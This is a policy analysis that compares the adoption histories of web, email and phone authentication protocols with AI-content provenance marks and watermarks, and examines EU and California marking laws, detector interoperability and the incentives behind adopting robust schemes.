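The consumer format contests are a weak guide to whether provenance marks will spread. Households bought video recorders for their own use, but a camera maker that signs photographs, or a website that preserves the signatures, pays for something that mostly helps other people judge what they see. Protocols that authenticate the source of a web page, an email or a phone call are a closer comparison.

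Two rough conditions help in comparing them. An organisation will add a mark when:

its own benefit + the penalty it avoids > the cost of adding the mark

It will take care that the mark is accurate when:

chance of detection × punishment > what it gains from a false statement

The penalty in the first condition usually comes from a gatekeeper, meaning a company or regulator that controls access to the audience the organisation wants to reach.

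### HTTPS and the browser warning

HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and uses a certificate to show that the browser has reached the site named in the address bar. Netscape introduced it in the 1990s, but most sites that didn't take payments or passwords went without it for years. Site owners had to buy certificates and go through the trouble of installing and renewing them, while the protection mainly benefited visitors. In 2015, only about 39% of the pages Firefox users loaded used HTTPS.

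Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates were free, and its software could obtain and renew them automatically. Browsers then pressured the remaining sites to encrypt. Chrome began marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure" in January 2017, and extended the warning to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. The share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS rose from 58% in mid-2017 to 81% in early 2020.

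Much of this growth came before the full warning, although site owners knew the warning was coming. Google had also ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in search since 2014. It's hard to say how much each change contributed, but free certificates made the warning easier to defend, because the owner of a small site could now remove it without paying.

HTTPS made it much harder to spy on web traffic or tamper with it. It did far less against fraud, because a phishing site can get a valid certificate for its own misleading address. The security company PhishLabs found HTTPS on fewer than 3% of phishing sites in late 2016 and on 49% two years later. Many visitors took the browser's padlock as a sign that a site was honest. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood what the padlock meant, and Chrome replaced it in 2023. Readers could misunderstand a Content Credentials icon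 in the same way.

Browser makers also punished careless certificate issuers. In 2018, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers, after a dispute over improperly issued ones. Makers of C2PA checking tools can use their trust lists to penalize issuers in a similar way.

### DNSSEC and the risk of signing

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers so that an attacker can't substitute a false address. A domain's owner signs its records, the operator of the level above (here, .com) vouches for the owner's key, and the chain continues up to a single root key. The protection works only if the owner signs and the user's DNS service, usually run by an internet provider, checks the signature.

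The first version of DNSSEC appeared in 1997. Demand grew in 2008, when the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how easily attackers could plant false DNS answers, and operators signed the root in 2010 and .com in 2011. Even so, Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues found in a 2017 paper that only about 1% of .com domains had signatures. Of the DNS services they studied, 82% requested signatures but only 12% checked them. By the mid-2020s, the share of .com domains with signatures was still only around 4%.

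Signing a domain with DNSSEC is riskier for its owner than leaving it unsigned, because a domain with a faulty signature can't be reached by anyone whose DNS service checks signatures. In 2021, Slack's attempt to turn on DNSSEC made its service unreachable for some users for up to a day. Owners also had less to gain from DNSSEC once HTTPS spread, because an attacker who diverts a visitor to a false server still lacks the right certificate. Software updates had meanwhile made Kaminsky's attack much harder, so it's difficult to find any harm that DNSSEC's slow uptake has caused.

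The Netherlands and Sweden are exceptions. Their domain registries gave discounts for signed domains, and more than half of Dutch domains are now signed. The discounts were small, but registrars, the companies that sell domains, could sign thousands of domains at once with one software change.

C2PA could repeat DNSSEC's mistake if checking tools show an alarming message for a damaged manifest but nothing for a missing one. Publishers would then be safer not signing.

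### Email and the large mailbox providers

Email originally let a sender put any address in the From line. Three protocols now restrict this. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a signature to each message. A fraudster could pass both checks with a domain of their own and still show the recipient a bank's address, so DMARC, introduced in 2012 by a group that included Google, Microsoft, PayPal and Yahoo, adds a comparison:

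pass = (SPF passes or DKIM passes) for a domain that matches the From line

The domain's owner also publishes a policy asking receiving servers to accept, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

DMARC generalised earlier private arrangements. In 2008 Gmail began rejecting unsigned messages sent under the PayPal or eBay name, because both companies had committed to signing all their mail. A missing signature on such a message was therefore strong evidence of fraud, even though most other email was unsigned.

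Few other domains followed. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues found a DMARC policy on only about 1% of a million popular domains in 2015. Yahoo had adopted a strict policy in 2014, asking other providers to reject mail that failed the check. Many mailing lists then stopped working for Yahoo users, because the lists altered messages when forwarding them, which broke the signatures. Social networks break C2PA's hard binding in much the same way when they recompress pictures.

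The trend changed when the largest mailbox providers began requiring authentication. From February 2024, anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts needed SPF, DKIM and at least a minimal DMARC policy, and Yahoo introduced similar rules. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer over the year. This is stronger evidence that a gatekeeper can drive adoption than the history of HTTPS, because the rule took effect on a clear date and the technology had barely changed for a decade.

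The effect on fraud was narrower. Criminals found it harder to use a company's exact address, but they could still register a similar one or break into a real account. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) reports that phishing and spoofing, by email and other means, again topped the FBI's list of internet crime complaints in 2025, with a record 191,000.

### P3P and the false privacy label

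The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium made an official standard in 2002, was a format for machine-readable privacy policies. A website described what data it collected and why, and a browser could compare that description with the user's preferences. Sites could also send a compact version of the policy, a string of short codes, with their cookies.

A major browser enforced P3P from the start. Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001 and soon the dominant browser, blocked cookies from third parties such as advertisers by default unless they came with an acceptable compact policy, a set of codes describing privacy practices. Companies that relied on those cookies therefore had a reason to send one. But Internet Explorer couldn't verify that a policy was true, and it ignored codes it didn't recognise. Google later sent the text "This is not a P3P policy!"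 in place of the codes, and Internet Explorer accepted its cookies.

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found errors in 11,176 of the compact policies collected from 33,139 websites, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid policy from online advice on how to stop Internet Explorer blocking cookies. The count covers only mistakes that software could detect, such as missing or contradictory codes, so the share of policies that misdescribed a company's behaviour may have been higher. Full policies were less common. Surveys in the mid-2000s found them on about 10% of the sites that typical searches returned.

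No other major browser gave P3P a comparable role, Microsoft dropped support in Windows 10, and the consortium declared the standard obsolete in 2018. There is little sign that P3P improved anyone's privacy. Many companies had added labels to avoid the penalty for having none, but almost nobody punished them for false labels.

### STIR/SHAKEN and the signed phone call

The phone network has long allowed callers to display a number that isn't theirs, because its designers assumed that only trusted companies would connect calls. A pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN adds a signature to the call. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telecommunications regulator, describes the system. The phone company that puts a call onto the network signs a short record containing its own name, the caller's number and an attestation level, and sends it with the call.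 The receiving company checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

The three attestation levels are close to the distinctions that C2PA draws between statements a signer vouches for and statements it passes on:

| Level | What the phone company states | A similar provenance claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number | A camera maker vouches for what its sensor recorded |
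| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the right to the number | An editing program signs a caption that a known user typed |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | A social network signs an upload without knowing its history |

Even an accurate A-level attestation doesn't show that a call is honest. A scammer who rents a number has every right to display it.

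Congress passed a law in late 2019 that led the FCC to require signing from 30 June 2021. The rule applies only to internet-based phone networks, and the signature disappears if a call crosses an older link. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) calls this the "partial deployment problem". If every link keeps signatures 90% of the time, a call that crosses four links arrives signed 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The same arithmetic applies to a picture that passes through four products. One proposed remedy is to send the signed record separately, through a service where the receiving company can collect it. This resembles C2PA's repositories of stored manifests.

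The share of calls arriving with a signature has risen recently, after a slow start. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) put it at 38.0%, an 18-month low, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* put it at 44.4%. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reported 54.8%, the highest the company had seen. That total included 33.8% of all calls signed at level A, 5.7% at B and 8.0% at C, and the remaining 7.3% is unexplained. TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects its data from hundreds of phone companies that use its products, so the national share may differ.

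Participation is very uneven. TNS (2026), another vendor, reported that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. Old equipment explains part of the gap, but TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls over older links to hide who signed them. People can similarly get rid of an image's provenance manifest by taking a screenshot.

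False attestations have been as serious a problem as missing ones. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated voice imitating President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC found that a phone company, Lingo Telecom, had given A-level attestations, the highest level, to 3,978 of these calls, all with a spoofed number. The signatures were valid, but Lingo had accepted its customer's assurance about the right to use the number without checking it.

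Other evidence shows that this was not an isolated failure. A bankers' association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large companies, and told the FCC that more than half had A- or B-level attestations. The August figures from TransNexus are less bleak. Robocalls, which are automated or prerecorded calls, made up 1.6% of calls at level A, 3.8% at B and 7.8% at C, so the level does carry some information. But level A is so common that it still accounted for a large share of the robocalls whose level is known:

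(33.8 × 1.6) / (33.8 × 1.6 + 5.7 × 3.8 + 8.0 × 7.8) = 39%

Phone companies that signed calls carelessly faced little risk of losing the right to sign. The governance body that can withdraw that right told the FCC that it had permanently done so on its own initiative only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It had acted against some other companies after FCC enforcement. As far as the FCC knew, the body had never suspended or removed a certificate issuer. Yet in one firm's sample, 45 carriers accounted for 90% of problem calls, so removing a few dozen signers might have done more good than recruiting hundreds of new ones.

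Signatures did help investigators. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that in 65% of that year's investigations into suspect calls, the company where the call originated had signed it. Even when the attestation is false, the signature gives investigators a company to question. Signed manifests could similarly help them trace pictures.

Robocalls have barely declined. AARP (2020) cites an industry estimate of 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, before the mandate. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, and says the annual total had stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. At the June 2026 rate reported in YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), the annual total would be about 51 billion.

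These totals include reminders from pharmacies and schools. Altwlkany and colleagues cite lower figures, apparently limited to scam and telemarketing calls, which averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, a six-year high. Reported losses to phone fraud that year were $1.1 billion. But the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received about 48% fewer complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal 2025 than in 2021, although the number had risen from the previous year. The FTC also notes that all major phone companies now offer call blocking, which could explain much of the fall. STIR/SHAKEN may still have contributed, because blocking software uses attestation levels as one of its inputs.

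Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that the system has not been effective. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) found that unsolicited calls were slowly declining but that robocallers had adapted to signing. The mandate seems more likely to have had a small benefit than none, though nobody knows how many robocalls there would have been without it.

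The FCC's May 2026 proposal addresses both weaknesses. It would specify what a company must verify before giving an A-level attestation, require the governance body to investigate suspect signers, and forbid companies from accepting unsigned calls over internet-based networks.

### What the successful protocols had in common

| Protocol | Who paid | Who gained most | Penalty for absence | Punishment for false statements | Result |
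|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Website owners | Visitors | Browser warnings | Browsers dropped careless certificate issuers | Nearly universal, including on phishing sites |
| DNSSEC | Domain owners and DNS services | Internet users | None, though a few registries gave discounts | DNS services that check reject bad signatures | Rare in .com, common in the Netherlands and Sweden |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Email senders | Recipients and impersonated companies | Mailbox providers limit or reject mail | Mailbox providers reject mail that fails a strict policy | Widespread among bulk senders, with less exact impersonation |
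| STIR/SHAKEN | Phone companies | People receiving calls | A legal duty, but most unsigned calls still connect | Rare | Just over half of calls signed, robocalls roughly steady |
| P3P | Websites | Visitors, in theory | Internet Explorer blocked cookies | Almost none | Many false labels, then abandonment |

Penalties for not using a protocol increased adoption, but the effect of adoption depended on whether a machine could check the claim being made. A browser can test whether a server holds the key for a domain, and a mailbox provider can test whether a signature matches the From line. But a browser can't tell whether a company that promises in its P3P policy to delete customers' data actually does so, and a phone company receiving a call can't tell whether the company that sent it verified the customer's number.

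Provenance records contain both kinds of claim. A tool can check that a picture's hash matches the manifest, but it can't check from the signature alone that a person edited the picture without AI. A rule that only required a manifest would therefore encourage manifests that disclose as little as possible. Nemecek and colleagues' misleading manifest would satisfy it. An AI watermark helps because it gives a tool some independent evidence about the signer's statement.

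Visible rewards encourage adoption less effectively than penalties. Browsers used to show a company's name, often in green, if the company had bought an "extended validation" certificate for its website. Chrome's researchers found that removing the name barely changed users' behavior, and both Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar in 2019. Similarly, if platforms display a small icon on signed pictures, few people may notice when it is missing.

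### Penalising unsigned pictures

A platform can't easily copy the browser warning. "Not secure" is true of any unencrypted connection, whatever the site owner's intentions, but a missing signature says little about whether a picture is deceptive. Suppose a fraction d of pictures are deceptive and unsigned, and a fraction s of the honest ones carry signatures. If a platform warned about every unsigned picture, the share of warnings that landed on deceptive ones would be:

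d / (d + (1 − d)(1 − s))

If 2% of pictures were deceptive and 5% of honest pictures were signed, only 2.1% of warnings on unsigned pictures would be on deceptive ones. Even if 95% of honest pictures were signed, the figure would be 29%. Users would learn to ignore the warnings or, worse, come to distrust genuine photographs from older phones.

A missing signature is also harder to fix on a picture than missing encryption is on a website. The owner of an unencrypted site can install a free certificate and remove the warning from every page, including old ones, but nobody can add a capture signature to a photograph taken in 2015. Sometimes the platform itself has stripped the manifest, and a warning would then penalise users for the platform's own processing.

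Commercial incentives support the same conclusion. Websites couldn't realistically turn away Chrome's users, so they had to respond to its warnings, but a social network that hid unsigned pictures would lose posts to its competitors. Google has put SynthID checks into Chrome and Search, but these help users who ask about a picture and don't pressure whoever left it unmarked.

Narrower penalties are more realistic. Gmail applied its strictest rules only to bulk senders, who had the resources to comply and the most to lose. A platform could similarly require provenance records from advertisers, or an app store could require image generators to mark their output. Platforms could also copy Gmail's arrangement with PayPal. If a news agency promised to sign every picture it published, a platform could reject unsigned pictures posted through the agency's account. A stranger's fake with the agency's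 logo on it would be harder to catch, because a picture has no From line for software to check.

Judging by STIR/SHAKEN, a legal mandate can only partly replace a commercial gatekeeper. The mandate brought more than 1,900 providers into the signing system, according to the system's governance body, STI-GA (2026), but it could not make old networks carry signatures or careless companies check their customers.

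### The protocols that left few records

All five protocols reached public use, and researchers measured each of them for years. Many others failed earlier and left little more than a specification. A history based on the well-documented cases will probably overstate how often authentication protocols spread, and may exaggerate the importance of whatever the surviving protocols had in common.

Standards can fail even when gatekeepers such as browser makers support them. By 2012, every major browser supported Do Not Track, a setting that asked websites not to track users across the web. Most websites ignored the request, and browsers did nothing to those that did. The group developing the standard closed in 2019. PICS, a 1990s format for labelling web pages with content ratings, had support in Internet Explorer, but few sites labelled themselves.

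SSH, which encrypts remote logins to computers, replaced older unprotected tools without much pressure from any gatekeeper, because the people who installed it were protecting their own machines. Broadcasters that sign their own footage have a similar motive.

These five histories give some reason to expect that penalties will do more for adoption than publicity, and that the people a protocol is meant to stop will adapt to it, but each had several causes, so they can't show how much any one cause matters. Phishing sites got certificates, and robocallers got A-level attestations. Unlike either group, makers of deceptive pictures can simply post them with no mark and lose almost nothing.

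## What the law requires of marks and detectors

Governments now impose most of the penalties for failing to mark AI content, whereas browser makers and mailbox providers imposed the penalties that spread HTTPS and email authentication. The European Union requires AI companies of every size to mark what their systems produce and make the marks detectable. California requires much the same of large companies, for images, audio and video. Neither law names a scheme, but together they come close to making C2PA the standard for signed metadata, because no rival fits their wording as well. They don't settle which watermark will win, though a European deadline on 2 February 2027 could affect the outcome.

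| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New AI systems must mark their output | Large generators must mark media and offer a free detector |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems already on the market must do the same | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Duties begin for large platforms and for sites that host AI models |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the EU's code must make their detectors work together | |
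| 1 January 2028 | | Duties begin for makers of new cameras, phones and recorders |

Laws of this kind are still rare. Of the 43 legislative texts that Fábrega and colleagues collected from 2022 to the start of 2025, 36 were failed bills. They argue that AI companies have little commercial reason to mark their output, since the marks may put off some customers.

### Europe's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The Act exempts tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the user's material (凤凰网, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026, a Chinese news report). Fines can reach €15 million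 or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December (DLA Piper, 2026), so they must now comply too.

The Act doesn't define what makes a mark robust or reliable enough. To fill that gap, independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives found the Code adequate in July, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply.

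The Code concludes that no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements. Signatories must therefore mark images, audio, video, and text inside files such as PDFs with two layers: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Fingerprints are optional and don't count as a layer. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. A company may use a single technique for other media if it can prove to the authorities that the technique works at least as well as two layers.

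Some large signatories appeared to be missing a layer of marking this autumn: OpenAI on audio and PDFs, and Anthropic on Claude's image files. This doesn't prove a breach, because the companies' published descriptions may have been out of date and older systems still had time to comply. But it is a simple thing for regulators to check now.

For metadata, the Code requires signatories to follow "relevant established standards or best practices" and to sign and time-stamp the information. Its rules on marking don't mention C2PA, and JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft didn't endorse it either. But the Code's drafters found existing interoperability standards only for signed metadata, and C2PA is the only such standard for AI media with a large following, so a company that invented its own format would have to explain why other people's tools couldn't read it.

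The watermark rules are much more open. Any imperceptible watermark is allowed if it performs well enough, and a company may get one from another provider. This helps Google, because a small company without watermarking experts can adopt SynthID and use Google's detector, though it remains legally responsible for the result. The Code also makes SynthID harder to leave, because a company that replaces its detector must ensure the new one can read its old marks. This requirement lets the public keep checking old images, but it also gives an advantage to whichever watermark is adopted first.

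The Code is weakest on what happens after a file leaves the generator. Social networks and search engines that sign it are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata. Developers of open-source models need only advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks.

### Who tests the marks

Signatories must test their marks against ordinary processing, such as compression, screenshots, cropping and translation, and against deliberate attacks. The Code sets no minimum score. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company designs its own tests and reports its own results, which national authorities may review.

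Without a common test, detection rates for text watermarks are hard to compare. OpenAI's own tests found textGrain in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology, at a 1% false positive target. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, also at a 1% false positive rate. Its detector found the mark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and in 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. The tests used different models and writing tasks, and the paper used a simpler detector than Google's trained one, so the gap doesn't show that textGrain is twice as good. A regulator can't easily tell whether a company that reports 39% has a poor watermark or chose a harder test.

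The detector did worse on computer code, giving a watermarked sample a higher score than an unmarked one only about 55% to 57% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Code is subject to the same marking duty as other text, but a company could watermark everything and still produce a large amount of output that nobody can detect. It could also switch the watermark off for code without outsiders noticing.

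Enforcement is only beginning. 凤凰网 describes Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October 2026, as the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. It can inspect companies, fine them and order them to stop using a system. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper from October, proposes a certificate that would make a company's compliance easier for such bodies to audit. Letting companies test themselves with little inspection resembles the arrangement under which phone companies gave robocallers the highest attestation level.

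### Who has signed

The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 103 signatories to the part of the Code on marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which releases open-weight image models. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, ElevenLabs, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list. Their absence doesn't mean they refused, because the list is still open and some may be complying in other ways.

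Companies that don't sign the Code have to convince each country's authority separately that their methods are adequate, while signatories can point to the Code. The law firm Gleiss Lutz advises non-signatories to follow the Code's standards anyway. The Code is therefore likely to influence many companies that haven't signed it.

Google signed the Code of Practice on 24 July, in a post that PPC Land described as openly critical of the EU's rules in places. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners on SynthID. Of these, only OpenAI has signed, so the February deadline doesn't directly bind the other four. But the Act itself still requires interoperable marks from any of them that offer generators in the EU.

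### Four ways to make detectors work together

At present, a tool that wants to check an image for every company's watermark has to try each detector in turn, as the news standards body IPTC points out. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of four remedies:

| Route | How a check would work | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Common query interface | A tool sends the file to different companies' detectors in a standard format | A browser extension that reads Adobe's and Digimarc's watermarks |
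| Public signpost | A tool reads an open mark in the content and learns which detector to use | None at large scale |
| Shared detector | A consortium runs one detector for all its members' marks | Google's SynthID Detector, though Google runs it alone |
| Comparable solution | Any other method that works as well | None yet |

How well these remedies work could decide whether the watermark market tips. In the earlier model of two rival schemes, an adopter of scheme A got network benefits only from A's share of the market, x. Suppose that interoperability now also gives A's adopters a fraction q of the benefit from B's share, and the reverse. A newcomer then picks A when:

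x > 1/2 + (rB − rA) / (2b × (1 − q))

In the example where B was better by 0.3 and the network weight b was 2, A needed 57.5% of the market to keep newcomers from choosing B. If q is 0.8, A needs 87.5%. If q is 0.85 or more, newcomers choose the better watermark however large A's lead is. Weak interoperability would leave SynthID's lead mostly intact, while strong interoperability would make quality and price matter much more.

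A common query interface would mainly help companies with their own watermarks. Meta or OpenAI could keep its detector on its own servers and answer queries from any checking tool, so neither would need to adopt SynthID to reach Google's audience. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes the best precedent. Adobe and Digimarc demonstrated one browser extension that detects both companies' watermarks, fetches the matching C2PA record and displays the image's history. The extension works because C2PA's specification defines how independent companies look up each other's records. The demonstration doesn't show that rival AI companies will answer queries about images with no stored record. For text, Nemecek and colleagues reported in September that no shared interface existed.

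Asking many detectors also produces more false positives. If k detectors make independent errors, each at a rate f, the chance that at least one wrongly flags an unmarked item is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Ten text detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each would together flag 9.6% of human-written passages. To bring the total down to 1%, each would need a rate of about 0.1%, and would then miss more watermarked text.

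A signpost avoids this problem because it directs the tool to a single detector. Signposts would mostly benefit small AI companies and specialist vendors, whose detectors few people would otherwise think to try. Adobe's open TrustMark watermark could plausibly serve as the signpost. Its high rate of false readings would matter less in this role, since a false signpost only sends the tool to a detector that finds nothing. A lost signpost is more serious. If the signpost survives 90% of the time and the main watermark 95%, and the two fail independently, a tool that relies on both will succeed only 85.5% of the time. The Code lets tools use signposts without depending on them, so a tool could try every detector when it finds no signpost.

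Anyone can read a signpost, including people who want to remove it or copy it onto a real photograph. A signpost also takes up some of the limited room for watermarks in an image, and the Code forbids interoperability methods that weaken the other marks. Short text barely has room for one watermark, let alone a signpost.

A shared detector would be the easiest option for Google and OpenAI, because Google's website already checks for both companies' marks. But the Code requires a consortium open to any signatory, including small companies, and a detector that treats its members alike. It isn't clear whether Google could satisfy this by letting every signatory use SynthID, which would help SynthID become the default. If Google had to include other companies' watermarks too, Meta could join with its own and gain access to Google's users.

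The last route, a comparable solution, favours large companies that can afford to design something new and defend it to regulators. Companies that miss the deadline could also use it as a loophole.

With two months left, the large signatories had not made clear which route they would take. 凤凰网 reported on 2 December that EU-wide technical standards for marking and the details of detector interoperability were still unfinished. The Commission planned to launch two task forces of signatories in September to share methods. The first solutions will probably be modest and built on existing detectors, because a signpost would require an agreed list of codes and changes to every participating generator.

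### California's law

California's AI Transparency Act sets separate duties for generators, platforms, model-hosting sites and device makers. The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942 and amended it in 2025 through AB 853. The amendment delayed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025).

The first duties apply to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. *California Assembly Bill 853* requires them to offer a free detection tool that lets people check whether the company's system created or altered an image, video or sound file, and that shows any system provenance data it finds. The law doesn't cover text. The company must also offer users a visible label and include a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system, the time and the individual item. The hidden disclosure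 must be very hard to remove, where feasible, and consistent with widely accepted industry standards.

These requirements favor different techniques. C2PA metadata easily holds all that information and follows an industry standard, but a screenshot removes it. SynthID is more durable, but Google controls its image detector, and no standards body has issued a specification for it. The safest course for a company is to use both, or a watermark that links to a stored C2PA record.

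From 1 January 2027, social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data in the content they distribute. They must tell users when reliable data shows that AI generated the content or that a camera captured it, and let users inspect the details. They also may not knowingly strip the data if preserving it is technically feasible. This could do more for C2PA than anything in the EU's Code, since people seldom see manifests largely because platforms discard them.

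The platform duties cover only data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body. C2PA is the obvious candidate. A platform could argue that the industry coalition behind it isn't an established standards body, but ISO approval would settle that. A platform could probably ignore SynthID, so the law gives C2PA a large advantage over watermarks on American platforms.

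Also from January 2027, sites that offer generative models for download may not knowingly host systems that don't add the required disclosures. This rule covers open-weight models, which the other duties largely don't, but people who download a compliant model can still delete the marking step.

California requires cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale there from 2028 to add a hidden disclosure by default, naming the maker, the device and the time, as far as established standards allow. Apple's Reference Image wouldn't satisfy this by itself, because it works only when the user selects a special mode. Apple could add C2PA credentials to ordinary photographs, or it might argue that the unsigned metadata cameras have recorded for decades is enough, since the law doesn't clearly require a signature. If California's attorney general accepted that argument, the requirement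 would have very little effect.

Violations cost $5,000 a day (Terms.Law (2026)), so one continuous violation would cost about $1.8 million a year. That is small for a company the size of Google or Meta, though several violations at once would add up. The EU's maximum fines are a much stronger deterrent.

No court appears to have blocked the Act. xAI has sued California over a different AI law, AB 2013, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. The judge found that xAI had not shown, at that stage, that AB 2013 violated its right to free speech, and the law remains in force while the case continues (JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*). A challenge to the marking rules could raise similar arguments. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive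 order can't repeal them. AlgeriaTech's *A New Baseline for Generative AI Disclosure* reports that most legal analysts advised companies to assume the Act was enforceable until a court ruled otherwise.

### Open and restricted detectors

Both laws require detectors that people can use, but a usable detector isn't necessarily one they can inspect. Anyone can run a fully open detector, study its code and measure its errors. The owner of a restricted detector keeps the software on its own servers and decides who can query it, how many times, and how much detail the results include.

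The main argument for openness is accountability. The company that sells an AI system usually also runs the detector, chooses its threshold and handles complaints about its mistakes. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a person whose writing Claude's detector wrongly flagged would have to challenge the result using Anthropic's own tool. A company could also give each customer a separate key, which would let it trace text back to them. Anthropic denies that its watermark identifies anyone, and the published method doesn't do so, but no external test can confirm how a company assigns its keys.

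Secrecy also makes it harder to correct false rumours. After Anthropic announced its watermark in August, some users cancelled their subscriptions, and an unproven tool for removing the mark collected more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week. Many users believed that the watermark would ruin computer code. Nemecek and colleagues found that watermarking made code from one model less often correct, by at most three percentage points, and caused no measurable loss on a second model. But they used the public version of SynthID-Text because they couldn't test Claude's watermark. They want companies to release matching samples with and without the watermark, disclose their settings and submit to accredited audits.

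The main argument for restricting access to detectors is that unlimited access makes oracle attacks easier. A score helps an attacker more than a yes-or-no answer, because it shows whether each small change is working. But auditors also need scores to check a company's threshold. Some experimental watermarks let anyone check for a mark without being able to forge it, though an attacker could still use the open detector to confirm that a removal attempt had worked.

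For text, companies also worry that people will act on a detector's mistakes. A teacher, for example, may treat a false positive as proof of cheating. Even a correct result can mislead, because Claude's watermark also appears in text the model only proofread (Stan, 2026, *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*).

If the public may see a company's AI-generated images, audio or video, the Code requires that the public have access to a free detector, but the company can run it as an online service and limit the rate of queries. Researchers, journalists, fact-checkers and regulators must get free access with no limit on volume. Google's public website bans bulk checking, so Google will have to serve these groups some other way. Users can download a digitally signed result that includes the file's hash, which gives them evidence if the company later changes its answer.

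Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves, and OpenAI has done so. Scott Aaronson, who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, told EUobserver he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

For images, the better compromise is probably a public service that gives simple answers, with detailed scores for independent auditors. For text, expert access makes sense while error rates are high, if the experts can publish what they find. The February deadline will complicate both arrangements. If many checking tools can pass queries to the same detector, an attacker can spread thousands of attempts across them, making it harder for the detector's owner to tell that they all come from one person.

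## Whether the more robust schemes are the ones adopted

Under the EU's code, companies test their own watermarks, so a weak mark can meet the legal duty. The evidence suggests that adoption depends on more than powerful backers. Companies choosing a mark also care whether it survives compression and leaves their pictures looking good, because they would hear complaints if it didn't. They have much less reason to care whether it resists deliberate removal or forgery, and the most widely adopted schemes are either weak against these attacks or largely untested against them.

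### Why a weak mark can spread

A buyer learns surprisingly little about a detector by trying it out. Suppose a company runs it on n unmarked pictures and gets no false positives. The true false positive rate, f, could still be as high as the value that solves this equation, which gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.025

Kazempourradi and colleagues used 85 pictures for their image watermarks. A test of that size can only show that the error rate is below 4.2%, even if it finds no errors. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,688 pictures with no errors. Resistance to attack is even harder to test, because the buyer has to guess what a future attacker will try.

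The companies that choose the mark also lose little when it fails. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) describes the same problem with cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could usually leave the loss with the customer. The British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, although they spent more on security.

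For a provenance mark, the loss falls mostly on the viewer who believes a fake. Let H be the yearly harm from the fakes a mark is meant to catch, r the share it catches, and s the share of the harm that falls on the company. The company will replace mark 1 with the better mark 2 only if:

extra cost < s × H × (r₂ − r₁)

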